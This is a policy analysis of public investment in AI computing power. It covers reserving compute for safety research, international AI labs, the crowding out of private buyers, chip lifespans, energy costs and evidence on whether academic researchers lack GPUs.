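Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Differential technology development* that funders identify which technologies in a related group raise a particular risk and which reduce it. Funders would then try to change the order in which the technologies arrive, by delaying the dangerous ones, advancing the protective ones, or both. Governments have already tried something similar with climate change by supporting low-emission energy.

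In a later book chapter, *Differential Technology Development*, co-author Sandberg describes how protective technologies work. Some modify the dangerous technology, as electronic locks do for nuclear weapons. Others shield people from it, as seat belts do, or replace it, as solar panels can replace coal. Solar power is also an example of what persistent support can achieve. The price of a panel has fallen by about 20 per cent each time the total number shipped has doubled, so ten doublings cut it by almost 90 per cent.

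The order in which technologies arrive could matter even if, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom has conjectured, people eventually invent everything that is possible. Sandberg notes that if vaccines had arrived before long sea voyages, they could have prevented the epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas. This partly answers the problem with the break-even sums. When a public machine brings a discovery forward by five years, usually only five years of benefits should be counted, but the benefit could be permanent if the earlier discovery puts a safeguard in place before the danger arrives.

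Speeding up protective technologies is also easier than stopping dangerous ones. Sandberg found that bans tend to fail when a technology is cheap to develop and many people want it. In 1996 the US Congress barred federal money for research that harms human embryos, but money from private funders and several states kept the research going. Refusing public compute to risky AI projects would probably achieve even less, because private companies own most of the machines.

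Reserving compute for protective research would apply the principle directly. Suppose the world's AI researchers use 950 units of compute to make models more capable and 50 to make them safer, and a government adds 10 more. Dividing the 10 in the same proportions would increase both kinds of research by 1 per cent. Reserving them all for safety would increase safety research by 20 per cent and leave capability research unchanged, assuming that companies do not cut their own safety work in response.

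A scheme could set aside a fixed number of GPU-hours and let a separate panel ask which risk each project would reduce. This is easiest when the effect is direct. For example, screening orders for synthetic DNA can stop somebody buying the parts of a dangerous virus. Sandberg expects the approach to work badly for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict, and AI is one of them. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell. OpenAI's safety researchers helped to develop training on human feedback, which later helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. Gan notes that genuine safety research can advance capability and that the two are hard to tell apart from outside.

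### Could public compute increase the danger?

General-purpose schemes are not designed to favour protective work. Start-ups backed by Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI fund can receive up to 1 million GPU-hours each, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. The fund's purpose is growth and national security, so some of that compute will make commercial AI more capable.

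*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) examines this objection with a model of developers who race to build a dangerous technology and choose how much to spend on safety. If the developers are alike, more expensive compute makes them safer only when extra resources improve performance faster than they improve safety. In that case, subsidizing compute for all developers would increase the danger.

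The results change when the subsidy goes to one developer. A large enough subsidy can make the chance of disaster as small as the government likes, presumably because a developer far ahead of its rivals has time to be careful. A subsidy usually helps if the developer is much more concerned about safety than its competitors, but often makes things worse if it is only slightly more concerned. One likely reason is that a slightly more careful developer joins the race without winning it and pushes the others to hurry. A government therefore cannot justify a subsidy just by showing that the recipient is more responsible than the average company.

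Most users of public compute are not in this race. A heart researcher with 50,000 GPU-hours does not put pressure on OpenAI, and existing public schemes are too small to speed up the leading companies noticeably. The objection applies mainly to very large awards and to subjects such as biology, where a model that designs useful proteins may also help someone design a harmful one. A scheme can deal with much of that risk by checking the most sensitive projects before it grants time and asking their leaders not to publish dangerous details.

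### Joint international laboratories

A country that finds its own programme too small can join with others. The best-known proposal is a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. *Building CERN for AI*, an early 2025 blueprint from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, put the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. That is at least three times the public money now on offer for all the EU's gigafactories.

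The laboratory would study how to make general-purpose AI reliable and understandable, scale up the most promising methods, and develop applications and hardware. It would do part of this work in-house, under tight security. Programme directors would fund outside teams to do the rest, following the model of ARPA, the American defence research agency that funded the forerunner of the internet. EU countries and close partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada would keep final control, with two expert boards advising them. The Centre for Future Generations argues that the EU's AI Factories cannot do this job because they have no targeted research strategy and none can spend enough on compute to buy more than about 5,000 leading Nvidia chips.

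A rival proposal, *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), would have countries such as Canada, Germany, Japan and Spain combine their national efforts in one public company that sells AI services. Airbus began in the late 1960s, when European governments pooled their aircraft industries to compete with Boeing, and it relied on state finance and advance orders. In AI, each country would run and adapt the shared models at home, much as national airlines once flew the same aircraft. *Airbus for AI* recommends that the company start with about four laboratories and existing open models, because a leading model of its own might cost $2 billion to train.

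Tan and colleagues doubt that a research consortium can produce anything people will use. They say a competitor needs one product strategy and "not 20 separate research agendas", and they criticize CERN-style proposals for having the wrong incentives. That criticism is fair if the aim is to rival ChatGPT. But a laboratory that studies how to make AI safe can succeed without customers, provided that companies adopt what it publishes.

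Both plans might reduce safety by adding another competitor to the race. The Centre for Future Generations wants its laboratory to eventually be able to advance the capabilities of the world's best systems. Such a laboratory might be only somewhat more cautious than its private rivals, and the 2023 model predicts that a subsidy will often backfire in that case. A laboratory limited to safety, testing and verification would avoid this problem, though it might struggle to recruit researchers who want to work on the most powerful models.

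Analysts disagree about whether middle-sized powers could compete at all. The Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that they have an advantage in supplying reliable AI, since industries with much to lose will pay for systems they can control and trust. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that middle powers cannot match the United States or China in every part of AI and should not try to become self-sufficient. Leicht's *The Moonshot* says more bluntly that middle powers are "not set up to do it at all" and that even well-funded American companies are struggling near the frontier. This pessimism is convincing about general-purpose models, but it does not rule out joint safety research, which needs less money.

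### Small budgets, foreign beneficiaries and elections

Public spending remains small even when governments call it historic. Microsoft said it would spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025, roughly 200 times the budget that Britain announced for its AI Research Resource in 2023. That gap matters much less to a government funding a neglected field, where the first studies often teach the most, than to one that wants to compete with Microsoft. Still, the Alignment Project could fund only about one applicant in thirteen, so a lack of money was limiting the field, although some of the rejected proposals were presumably weak.

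As with other published research, much of the benefit will go abroad. If half the benefit of the £100 million machine went to other countries, it would need to produce £8.5 million a year over 50 years, instead of £4.3 million, for Britain alone to break even. Foreign companies also sometimes buy firms that have used public supercomputers, as when the American chip maker AMD bought Silo, a Finnish AI company that had used Finnish and EU machines.

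Safety research is unusual because the funder gains when foreigners use the results. A British safety method protects Britain only if the leading American and Chinese developers adopt it. Other countries can also share the cost. Australia has joined the Alignment Project, and Canada's AI safety institute is contributing up to $1 million for Canadian researchers through CIFAR, a research organisation. Sandberg adds that a good protective project needs only one willing funder, so several governments with different opinions are more likely to support it than a single committee, although each may still be tempted to wait for others to pay.

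The most awkward objection to an argument about benefits over 50 years is that governments change their minds much sooner. In 2023 Britain's Conservative government promised its safety institute steady yearly funding until 2030, but made the money conditional on continued need. Labour kept the institute when it took office in 2024, but new governments have cancelled supercomputers their predecessors had announced. Smaller promises are less secure. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute said that a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer, but a later notice on its *The Alignment Project* page said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

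A 3.5 per cent chance each year that political decisions will end a programme and stop its benefits has almost the same effect as doubling the discount rate from 3.5 to 7 per cent. To break even, the machine would then have to produce over £7 million a year instead of £4.3 million. This risk applies to skilled teams and shared facilities, which need money every year, but much less to published knowledge, which a later government cannot withdraw.

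Davies and Vipra recommend long-term targets and budgets that leave officials free to change how they meet the targets. CEPS's *The EU's (giga)factory strategy needs a Goldilocks approach* (2025) similarly recommends that Europe give its AI sites long-term missions and include technical safety research. An international treaty would bind governments more firmly, because a country that pulled out would break a public commitment to its partners. But a treaty would also make a laboratory much harder to close if its research stopped being useful.

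## The arguments against state investment

Opponents of public compute often point to how much companies already spend. The four largest American cloud and data-centre companies are investing about $725 billion of capital in 2026, nearly 80 per cent more than in 2025, according to the non-profit The Good Lobby. Governments have offered up to €10 billion (roughly $11 billion) for all the EU's gigafactories. Nvidia takes in that much in about nine days, based on the $115.8 billion in revenue that NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Q3 Earnings* reported for the three months to 25 October. If governments spread the €10 billion evenly over eight years, each year's payment would equal little more than one day of Nvidia's sales.

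Simon Grimm, in *Compute für alle*, concludes that Europe should leave building data centres to companies. A state can buy oil and store it, but a data centre is a complicated project that pays for itself only if private customers keep using it. Lenders often want a company as rich as Google or Amazon to back the project. Grimm also criticises the EU's planned sites as badly conceived and far smaller than those planned abroad.

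A small share of the world's computing power can still be a lot for the people who receive it. If every site won the maximum first-phase support, public buyers would spend €2 billion. At October 2026 prices, that would keep about 19,000 H100s running for five years, nearly four times what the US pilot offered American researchers. High private spending is also weak evidence of who benefits from it. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion in data-centre products that Nvidia sold last quarter. The argument is strong only if universities and small firms can get enough time on the hyperscalers' machines at a price they can afford.

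### Who goes without when the state buys

Economists say public spending crowds out private spending when it displaces private spending instead of adding to it. With chips, how much this happens depends on how quickly manufacturers can produce more.

When chip factories are already full, a government order raises the price of chips without increasing the supply. Suppose chipmakers will make 1 million AI chips next year and sell them for $40,000 each, and a government then orders 10,000. The price rises until private buyers give up 10,000 chips. If those buyers cut their orders by 1 per cent for every 1 per cent increase in price, that takes an increase of about $400. Private buyers then spend the same $40 billion as before and get 10,000 fewer chips, and the government's $404 million becomes extra revenue for the chip companies.

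The result changes if factories can respond to higher prices.

| Increase in output for each 1% rise in price | Price rise | Extra chips made | Chips private buyers give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 4% | 0.2% | 8,000 | 2,000 |

If state purchases push up the price of chips, the buyers who drop out are those least able to pay more. They are more likely to be start-ups and universities than companies like Microsoft, so a scheme for small users can take chips from other small users.

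The economist Austan Goolsbee found a similar problem with scientists. Most research spending goes on salaries, and a country cannot quickly train more researchers. His paper *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* uses American wage data to show that a significant part of any increase in government research funding raises the pay of existing researchers.

Chip production is growing. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that "our supply is growing" and that she expected revenue to rise by 75 per cent next year, according to NDTV's *Nvidia Reports $115 Billion In First Earnings Without Jensen Huang*. But if factories are already expanding as quickly as they can, an extra order will not increase supply. Grimm reports that rental prices for the best chips were rising quickly in 2026, which suggests that buyers wanted more than they could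 get. A government that buys chips for immediate delivery therefore probably takes most of them from other buyers.

Supporters can reply that the gigafactories are not buying for immediate delivery. A purchase commitment for 2028 or later gives manufacturers time to expand, so more of the chips bought should add to total supply. How much more depends on how far ahead chip makers need firm orders before they build new capacity. The EU's small first-phase commitment is unlikely to influence them much by itself.

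The arguments about scale and crowding out also weaken each other. If €10 billion is too small to matter beside private spending, it is too small to raise prices noticeably. When chip factories are at full capacity, though, even a small purchase takes chips from other buyers, so the case for public investment still depends on the new users' work having larger spillovers than the other buyers' work.

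Public money can displace private investment in buildings as well as chips. The Schwarz Group became less interested in the gigafactory scheme because the tender was long and complicated, according to The Next Web's *The EU's €20 billion plan for five AI gigafactories is falling apart*. If the company had won funding for the data centre it is building near Berlin, taxpayers would have supported a project it was willing to build anyway.

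Research does not show consistently whether public R&D adds to private R&D or replaces it. *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 1999) reviewed 35 years of statistical studies and found the results "ambivalent". Neither that review nor Fieldhouse and Mertens's later work studied purchases of computing power.

### How long the chips stay useful

Bertin Martens, an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, argued in March 2025 that a gigafactory would have to write off its Nvidia chips and buy new ones after about a year and a half (Reuters, in Allwork.Space, *Experts Cast Doubt On EU's $20 Billion Goal*, 2025). The chips would still work, but newer ones do more calculations for the same money and electricity, so the owner of the old chips could no longer match a competitor's prices.

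A chip's annual cost depends heavily on how long it stays useful. Chips bought for €100 million cost €67 million a year if they last 18 months, but only €20 million if they last five years. Public projects also take longer to plan than Martens thought the chips would last. *The AI Gigafactory* expects no gigafactory to open before 2028, nearly three years after the plan was announced. Leevi Saari, who took part in the Amsterdam discussion behind that essay, warned that much of the budget could go on chips that have already lost value by the time the sites open. A builder can avoid some of this loss by finishing the power supply and cooling first and ordering the chips late.

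Martens's estimate now looks too short. Nvidia launched the H100 in 2022, and customers were still paying $2.74 an hour to rent one in October 2026. Nvidia also shipped $2.4 billion of chips from the same generation to China last quarter, although this is weaker evidence because American export controls limit what Chinese customers can buy.

His argument is more convincing as a warning about competition. He objected to public money entering a spending race and asked what Europe would do with a leading model after training it. A company that wants to lead that race may need new chips every year or two, but a climate scientist can do good work on a four-year-old GPU. The useful life of a public machine therefore depends on its users, and a short useful life most weakens the case for sites built to train the largest models.

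A related worry is that governments will buy machines for the wrong kind of AI. In November 2025 the European Parliament's research service questioned whether the technology behind chatbots was reaching its limits, according to Science|Business. That doubt has not held up well, since Grimm attributes the rise in the price of renting chips to strong demand for ever-improving American models. Still, a site designed around one type of chip is hard to adapt, Kyosovska told the same publication.

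### Staff and speed

*A critique of the call for public AI* (2024) is Glenn Lockwood's line-by-line reply to Sitaraman and Pascal's plan for publicly owned AI. Lockwood worked at NERSC, a US Department of Energy supercomputing centre, and later joined Microsoft. He considers staffing the plan's biggest weakness. Sitaraman and Pascal hope that committed public servants will build AI systems for less than contractors charge, but people with those skills can earn far more doing similar work at a technology company. "You can't go down to the local Walmart and just buy AI expertise," he writes. Training new experts does not solve the problem if they leave as soon as companies want them.

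He also does not think a bigger salary budget would be enough without a clear mission and a workplace that supports the government's best people. Goolsbee's finding points to another difficulty. If the supply of engineers is limited, one effect of higher public salaries will be to raise what every employer has to pay them.

Lockwood also argues that companies have a stronger incentive than governments to build on time. In his published notes, he points out that AI companies can win or lose fortunes over a delay of a few months. If a public supercomputer opens six or twelve months late, some scientists wait for their results, but nobody loses a paying customer. He therefore expects companies to push themselves and their suppliers harder than governments do. He adds that politics influences where governments build, and that annual budgets can swing by 8 per cent, which makes it hard to keep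 staff and industrial partners.

Lockwood himself gives the best reply, which is that the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation have run national computing facilities successfully for decades by working with outside organisations. UT-Battelle, for example, runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory under contract, and companies such as IBM and HPE build the machines. The government can therefore provide public compute without employing everyone who runs it. Lockwood also suggests planning for constant turnover, as the Department of Energy already does when it hires young researchers to prepare programs for a new supercomputer, knowing that many will move to industry. Joint appointments and sabbaticals could bring some of them back.

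His objection is therefore much stronger against a state that wants to build every layer of AI than against one that wants to run a research computer. For research computers, the question is whether centres can keep enough engineers to open the machines on time and run them well.

### What else the money could buy

One argument against public computers is that the money could achieve more elsewhere. Anda Bologa, a researcher at the Center for European Policy Analysis, argued in a 2025 article that Europe needs more demand for AI, and that the AI Factories only increase supply. She reported that 13 per cent of European companies considered AI central to their business, against 49 per cent in the United States and 83 per cent in China. She thought the Commission's plan to spend €3.5 billion a year on helping industry and public bodies adopt AI might achieve more than spending "more than five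 times the funds" on gigafactories.

That comparison sets one year of spending on adoption against €20 billion that would be spent over several years and come mostly from private investors. At €3.5 billion a year, the adoption plan would cost €17.5 billion over five years, well above the most that governments have offered the gigafactories.

Her main point, which does not depend on the comparison, is that a company with no use for AI will not rent a GPU at any price. Small firms are furthest behind. Kyosovska and Renda report that about 41 per cent of large European companies used AI in 2024, but only 11 to 21 per cent of small and medium-sized ones. Martens also argues that applications that do not compete with the leading models need far less computing power, and that spreading them across many industries could raise productivity substantially.

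The Commission can answer that gigafactories will also help with adoption, since part of the public purchase is for finished AI services that small firms can use, but commercial clouds already sell such services. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a British company that makes AI-generated videos, told Bologa that start-ups soon reach the limits of public supercomputers and then rely on American clouds. Public services will raise adoption only if they offer something small firms cannot already buy, such as patient technical help or guarantees about their data.

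Governments could spend the money on researchers instead. If a researcher costs €100,000 a year, including taxes and office space, the same money would keep nearly five H100s running day and night for a year. A team of ten with no GPUs would probably gain more from the chips, but a team with idle GPUs would gain more from the researcher. The first few million euros of public compute are therefore easier to defend than the last few million, provided that the scheme gives priority to teams that are short of it.

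Some critics want governments to change rules instead of spending more. Science|Business' *EU's AI gigafactories need rethink, says industry* quotes a Mr Rabe of the industry group eco, whose members would prefer cheaper energy and easier planning permission to subsidies. Grimm gives the example of Germany, which went further than an EU directive requiring data centres above 500 kilowatts to report on their energy efficiency. Germany lowered the threshold to 300 kilowatts, set binding efficiency limits and required operators to reuse waste heat. The present government is loosening these rules, which costs taxpayers very little.

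Grimm accepts that easier permits would probably attract American companies first. But he thinks European manufacturers, especially those building robots that need instant responses, would benefit from nearby computing even if it first ran American models. Supporters of sovereign compute would disagree, because they care who controls the machines. Relaxing the efficiency and heat rules may also add to the environmental costs that other critics emphasise.

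### Electricity, water and neighbours

A large AI site uses as much electricity as a city. *From Chips to Grids*, a study of Europe's energy limits by the think tank interface, puts the capacity of the American company xAI's Colossus site at 280 to 300 megawatts and compares this with the demand of 250,000 European households. That number of households seems too low. Hajdari's *Europe is hungry for AI data centres* puts a typical European household's use at 3,600 kilowatt-hours a year, so a site drawing 290 megawatts continuously would use as much electricity as about 700,000 households. A medium-sized gigafactory running continuously at its full 120 megawatts would use as much as about 290,000.

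Europe's electricity networks cannot easily supply such sites. Hajdari reports that new data centres in Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin wait seven to ten years for a grid connection, and up to 13 in the most crowded places. Dublin has effectively stopped new connections until 2028, and the Netherlands and Frankfurt until at least 2030. In these places, a gigafactory that jumps the queue delays a factory, a housing development or a private data centre, so it crowds out other users of power as well as chips. interface warns that badly planned sites could become "power-intensive prestige projects" that hold back the switch to electricity elsewhere. A half-empty site would be especially wasteful, since it would take up grid capacity that others need while producing little computing.

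People who live near data centres may get little in return for hosting them. Data centres could account for around 10 per cent of the growth in EU electricity demand to 2030, but they employ few people, according to Social Europe's *Europe's AI revolution runs on public infrastructure*. They also need land, water and new transmission lines. xAI built its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days, and *The AI Gigafactory* says it has seriously harmed the lives of people nearby. Europe could build faster by copying that approach, but residents would lose protections they now have.

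Supporters reply that these costs depend on location and design. interface agrees that a well-placed, busy site can support low-carbon power and help keep the grid stable. But suitable places are scarce. Kyosovska and Renda found that, of the first 13 AI Factories, only those in Sweden and Finland would have electricity prices comparable to American and Chinese ones. Concentrating the gigafactories there would be cheaper and cleaner, but EuroHPC expects to spread them over at least seven countries. The Commission says the sites must use energy and water sustainably, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. Social Europe wants firmer terms, under which developers would help pay for grid expansion and add renewable generation.

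The total environmental impact also depends on how much public investment crowds out private computing. A public site using chips that would otherwise have run in a private data centre mostly moves electricity use elsewhere, while additional chips increase it. Critics therefore cannot blame the same chips in full for both displacing private computing and adding to emissions, and supporters cannot claim that a scheme expands the supply of computing with no environmental impact.

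### Critics of size and critics of the principle

Many of these critics object only to very large or commercially oriented sites. CEPS says there is "no doubt that Europe needs more compute" but that more compute alone will not fix its competitiveness. Julia Hess of interface told Science|Business that the EU should "start small", with modest capacity that it can adjust as the technology and demand change. Rabe doubted that European companies needed 100,000 chips on one site "in the first step". The EU has since moved partly towards the critics' position, with a tender that lets sites open smaller and expand later.

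These critics also do not reject public machines for research. A policy brief published by interface found the smaller AI Factories well suited to helping researchers train medium-sized models, though not to increasing commercial innovation across the EU. Lockwood believes governments have missed their chance to lead in AI, but he still sees a role for them in AI safety, AI for science and scientific computing, which often needs more precise arithmetic than AI does.

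The AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the power of technology companies, raises a more basic doubt. Its report *Redirecting Europe's AI Industrial Policy* (2024) asks the EU to examine whether investing in AI benefits society at all, and notes that the evidence for AI's effect on productivity is contested. The same doubt applies equally to Bologa's alternative of paying companies to adopt AI. The participants in the Amsterdam discussion wanted public institutions and citizens to first decide which uses of AI serve the public, then build what those uses require, which might include smaller shared systems.

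Supporters of research computing can defend a public machine by the results of the projects that use it, such as a better climate model or a safer medical tool, without proving that AI will make the whole economy more productive. But they have to show that those researchers would otherwise have gone without the computing power, and that it improved their work.

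## Whether researchers really lack compute

Two widely quoted figures on academics' limited computing power come from a survey of just 50 people. For *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) asked university AI researchers what they could use for a single project. The typical respondent could run four GPUs at once for a few days, and 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing. Allen and Taufer (2026) still relied on those figures in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* in November 2026.

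The Brown University team circulated the questionnaire for three weeks in April 2024 by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic chat groups. Respondents came from 35 institutions in several countries, and about 60 per cent were PhD students. People dissatisfied with their computers are more likely to answer such a survey, and a student may not know what a professor could get by asking. Even a random sample of 50 would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way on the 85 per cent figure.

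Researchers without a cloud budget may still be able to use computers their university owns. A university could buy a machine with eight A100s, the Nvidia chips that preceded the H100, for under $200,000, whereas reserving the same machine from Amazon for five years would cost about $650,000. The owner must also pay for power and staff, but the price difference gives universities a good reason to buy. Respondents complained more about sharing their universities' machines. One said the wait for GPUs could reach two or three days, and another said it grew much longer before deadlines. Two-thirds rated their cluster at 3 out of 5 or lower.

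### What four GPUs can do

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined papers on large general-purpose models from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024, and surveyed 229 of their lead authors. The median accepted paper used four GPUs, the same number found in the earlier, smaller study. The mean was 46 because a few papers used far more. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), which covers 13,921 papers on language processing, also found that a small group of papers used most of the reported computing power.

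Published papers are an imperfect guide to whether researchers lack compute. Only about one in six of the papers that Hao and colleagues reviewed stated how many GPUs it used. Where the team could compare a paper with its author's own account, 46 per cent of authors had used more GPUs than the paper reported and 15 per cent had used fewer. A bigger problem is that a researcher who could not get 500 GPUs probably did a smaller project instead, and the resulting paper would not show the shortage.

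Khandelwal and colleagues estimated how long a full training run would take such a researcher. They timed a few steps on several kinds of GPU, using the best settings they could find.

| Size of model (parameters) | Days on four RTX 3090s (desktop chips) | Days on four A100s | Days on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 410 million | 35 | 12 | 3 |
| 1 billion | 77 | 18 | 4 |
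| 2.8 billion | 485 | 71 | 15 |
| 6.9 billion | 1,769 | 170 | 32 |

A student with four A100s could train a model with 1 billion parameters in under three weeks. The same run would take 41 days with default settings, so part of the apparent shortage of chips was a lack of engineering skill. A model seven times larger would take nearly six months, and most research needs many runs. Researchers often can't speed up a run by using more machines, because 41 per cent of respondents said their university's cluster could not link GPUs in separate machines for one job.

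Seventeen per cent of the respondents reported training models with fewer than 1 billion parameters from scratch. Between 70 and 80 per cent used GPUs for tasks such as adapting existing models, running them or training small ones, and a majority said they would try experiments that need more compute if they had the hardware. Among the papers that Hao and colleagues classified, 13 per cent were about training from scratch. These figures do not show how many researchers avoided the subject because they could not afford it.

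CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found less sign of a compute shortage in an earlier survey of more than 400 AI researchers. More of them named talent than compute as important to a project's success, and more would have spent extra money on talent. They also turned down projects for lack of data more often than for lack of compute. Academics and industry researchers gave broadly similar answers about their use of compute and their concerns.

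Khandelwal's low satisfaction scores are unsurprising, since almost anyone would like a faster computer. CSET instead asked researchers to weigh compute against other needs, which is closer to the choice a research funder faces. Its survey predates the sharp rise in rents in 2026, but it is still good evidence that most AI researchers had more pressing problems than access to chips. An average can hide a minority with severe problems, some of whom work at institutions with hardly any machines.

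### Unequal access among universities

*An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) covers 102 German institutions. Of the 64 universities, 55 run at least one computing cluster, but only eight of the 38 universities of applied sciences do. Ten of the clusters it lists serve only particular research groups, and most outsiders must submit a proposal for peer review to use another twelve.

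Khandelwal's respondents also ranged from a professor at an American liberal arts college who had four desktop GPUs and no cluster to a Swiss researcher who expected the country's universities to share 10,000 H100s.

Researchers at the strongest universities use national machines most, although these machines should help to close such gaps. Allen and Taufer report that between 2014 and 2023 the most research-intensive American universities accounted for 71 per cent of users of shared national computing resources and about three-quarters of the computing time. That may partly reflect where computational scientists work. But writing a successful proposal also takes staff and experience, and money for those is becoming less equal. In the latest year, research spending rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million at the 90th percentile of the American computing departments surveyed, while it barely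 changed near the bottom.

### Public supply beside private supply

Companies built 87 of the 95 notable AI models released in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Academia produced one, universities and companies jointly produced five, and other organisations produced two. Epoch AI selects the models by hand for advancing the state of the art, historical importance or being widely cited, so the list does not cover every model.

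Industry's 92 per cent share also does not measure how badly universities need compute. It is strong evidence that they cannot build leading models, but weak evidence that they cannot do useful research. Academics led about three-quarters of the papers that Hao and colleagues reviewed, and most of those academics were not trying to build a rival to ChatGPT.

Stanford HAI puts the world's AI chips at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. The roughly 5,000 that the US pilot offered in August 2025 would be 0.03 per cent of that. Allen and Taufer say the pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. If they had all used the pilot's chips at once, each would have had five or six. That is hardly more than Khandelwal's typical respondent had, although H100s train models about twice as fast as A100s.

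Public machines as a whole make up a much larger share of AI supercomputing capacity than the pilot does. Epoch AI estimates that the private sector's share rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, which leaves a fifth for governments and universities. Public capacity grew 1.8-fold a year and private capacity 2.7-fold, which over six years multiplies public capacity about 34 times and private capacity nearly 390 times. Public researchers have gained a great deal of computing power but fallen far behind companies. That gap matters to researchers who want to study the largest models, but those who want to simulate a protein will care more about the growth.

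### Rents since October 2025

Researchers who rent chips now pay much more. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) tracks the price of one-year H100 contracts through a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers, sellers and cloud providers. The price fell to $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and rose to $2.35 by March 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, the price rose 60 per cent in the year to October 2026, which implies about $2.70. A $170,000 grant would have bought 100,000 GPU-hours in October 2025 but about 62,500 a year later.

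SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to demand for AI agents and for image and video generation. Supply was also limited, because memory chip prices rose sharply and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new servers. Prices rose even more for chips faster than the H100. Asianet Newsable, citing the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reported that between January and October prices rose 35 per cent for the H100, 120 per cent for the B200 and 160 per cent for the H200. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more than in January. Old chips normally lose value, so this is good evidence of a real shortage.

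In late November the market appeared to turn, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, a Taiwanese summary of that report, quotes an executive who said that rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped by 30 to 40 per cent in recent weeks. At a trading event for GPU contracts, 59 per cent of participants wanted to sell and 23 per cent wanted to buy.

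The price trackers show a smaller fall. SemiAnalysis found that contract rents for the B300 and GB300, two of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, fell 10 per cent in November, according to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. The start-up Liquid Compute's index showed the B300 falling 7 per cent, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour, but the price a year earlier was $4.55, as The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reported. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave $10.85 for the B300 on 28 November. The gap between these prices shows how little anyone knows about private contracts. The H100, H200 and B200 all became more expensive that week, so a laboratory renting H100s would not have seen a price cut.

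Some of the surplus comes from Asian data centres that had expected to rent to Chinese companies. After the United States tightened its export rules, they began offering the machines to American customers. Liquid Compute's chief executive expects this extra supply to be temporary. Other chips come from AI companies that rented too many and are now subletting them, according to World Journal's Chinese-language report *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*. The report adds that three price trackers still showed fairly stable rents in early December, though most of their data comes from smaller cloud companies.

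### Why small users lose out first

Rising rents hurt all renters, but small users also find that sellers stop offering what they want to buy. The largest AI companies sign four- or five-year contracts for tens of thousands of chips at a time. Cloud companies like these deals because one negotiation can fill a building and the promised income helps them borrow. Customers who want a few machines for a few weeks mostly get what is left over.

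Spare cloud capacity can disappear quickly. Cloud companies rarely change their prices for short rentals, so when demand jumps, the machines sell out before the price rises. In early 2026, half the providers that SemiAnalysis asked for 64 H100s or H200s had none available. AI companies also renewed their leases on older chips, which small customers might otherwise have rented.

A university group that needs 64 H100s for 60 days would pay about $253,000 at $2.74 per GPU-hour. If the provider rents only by the year, the bill is $1.54 million. Cloud companies often want as much as 30 per cent up front, according to the Wall Street Journal report. That would be about $460,000, more than the 60-day run itself would cost. A start-up may find an investor to guarantee the contract, but a group with a two-year grant cannot easily promise money it has not yet won.

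Contract terms can shut out small users even when prices are low. In 2025 a start-up backed by the Californian investor Y Combinator wanted 120 GPUs for two months and could not find a suitable contract. The shortage then worsened, and by the spring of 2026 customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Larger grants alone would not have secured chips in time, which strengthens the case for governments to reserve capacity for researchers.

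Small users may also be the first to benefit when the market loosens. Elon Musk said in December that prices were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs where network speed matters little, and rising for large, well-connected ones. His company SpaceX rents out chips and wants to rent more, so his remarks could help it in negotiations, but its own prices fit his claim about small blocks. Sen reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that the company had just cut rents for small Blackwell clusters from at least $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, which is still four times the rental price of an H100.

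### What a long queue shows

Public schemes turn away more applicants when demand rises. Australia's national scheme, which allocates time on the supercomputers Gadi and Setonix, used to accept about 70 to 80 per cent of applications. For 2026 the rate fell to the mid-40s, according to Garland's *While AI Data Centres Boom, Public Research Hits a Wall*. The centres that run the machines reported 245 applications, which together requested more than 2.2 billion hours, nearly three times what the centres could supply. If Garland's rounded rate is right, about 110 of those applications succeeded.

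Part of that fall occurred because successful projects tended to receive more hours than before. The machines also serve climate scientists, engineers and medical researchers, so AI may not account for the whole surge. Garland points out that unsuccessful applicants can rarely pay for their own computing, since only about 15 per cent of applications to Australia's main grant scheme for research projects succeed.

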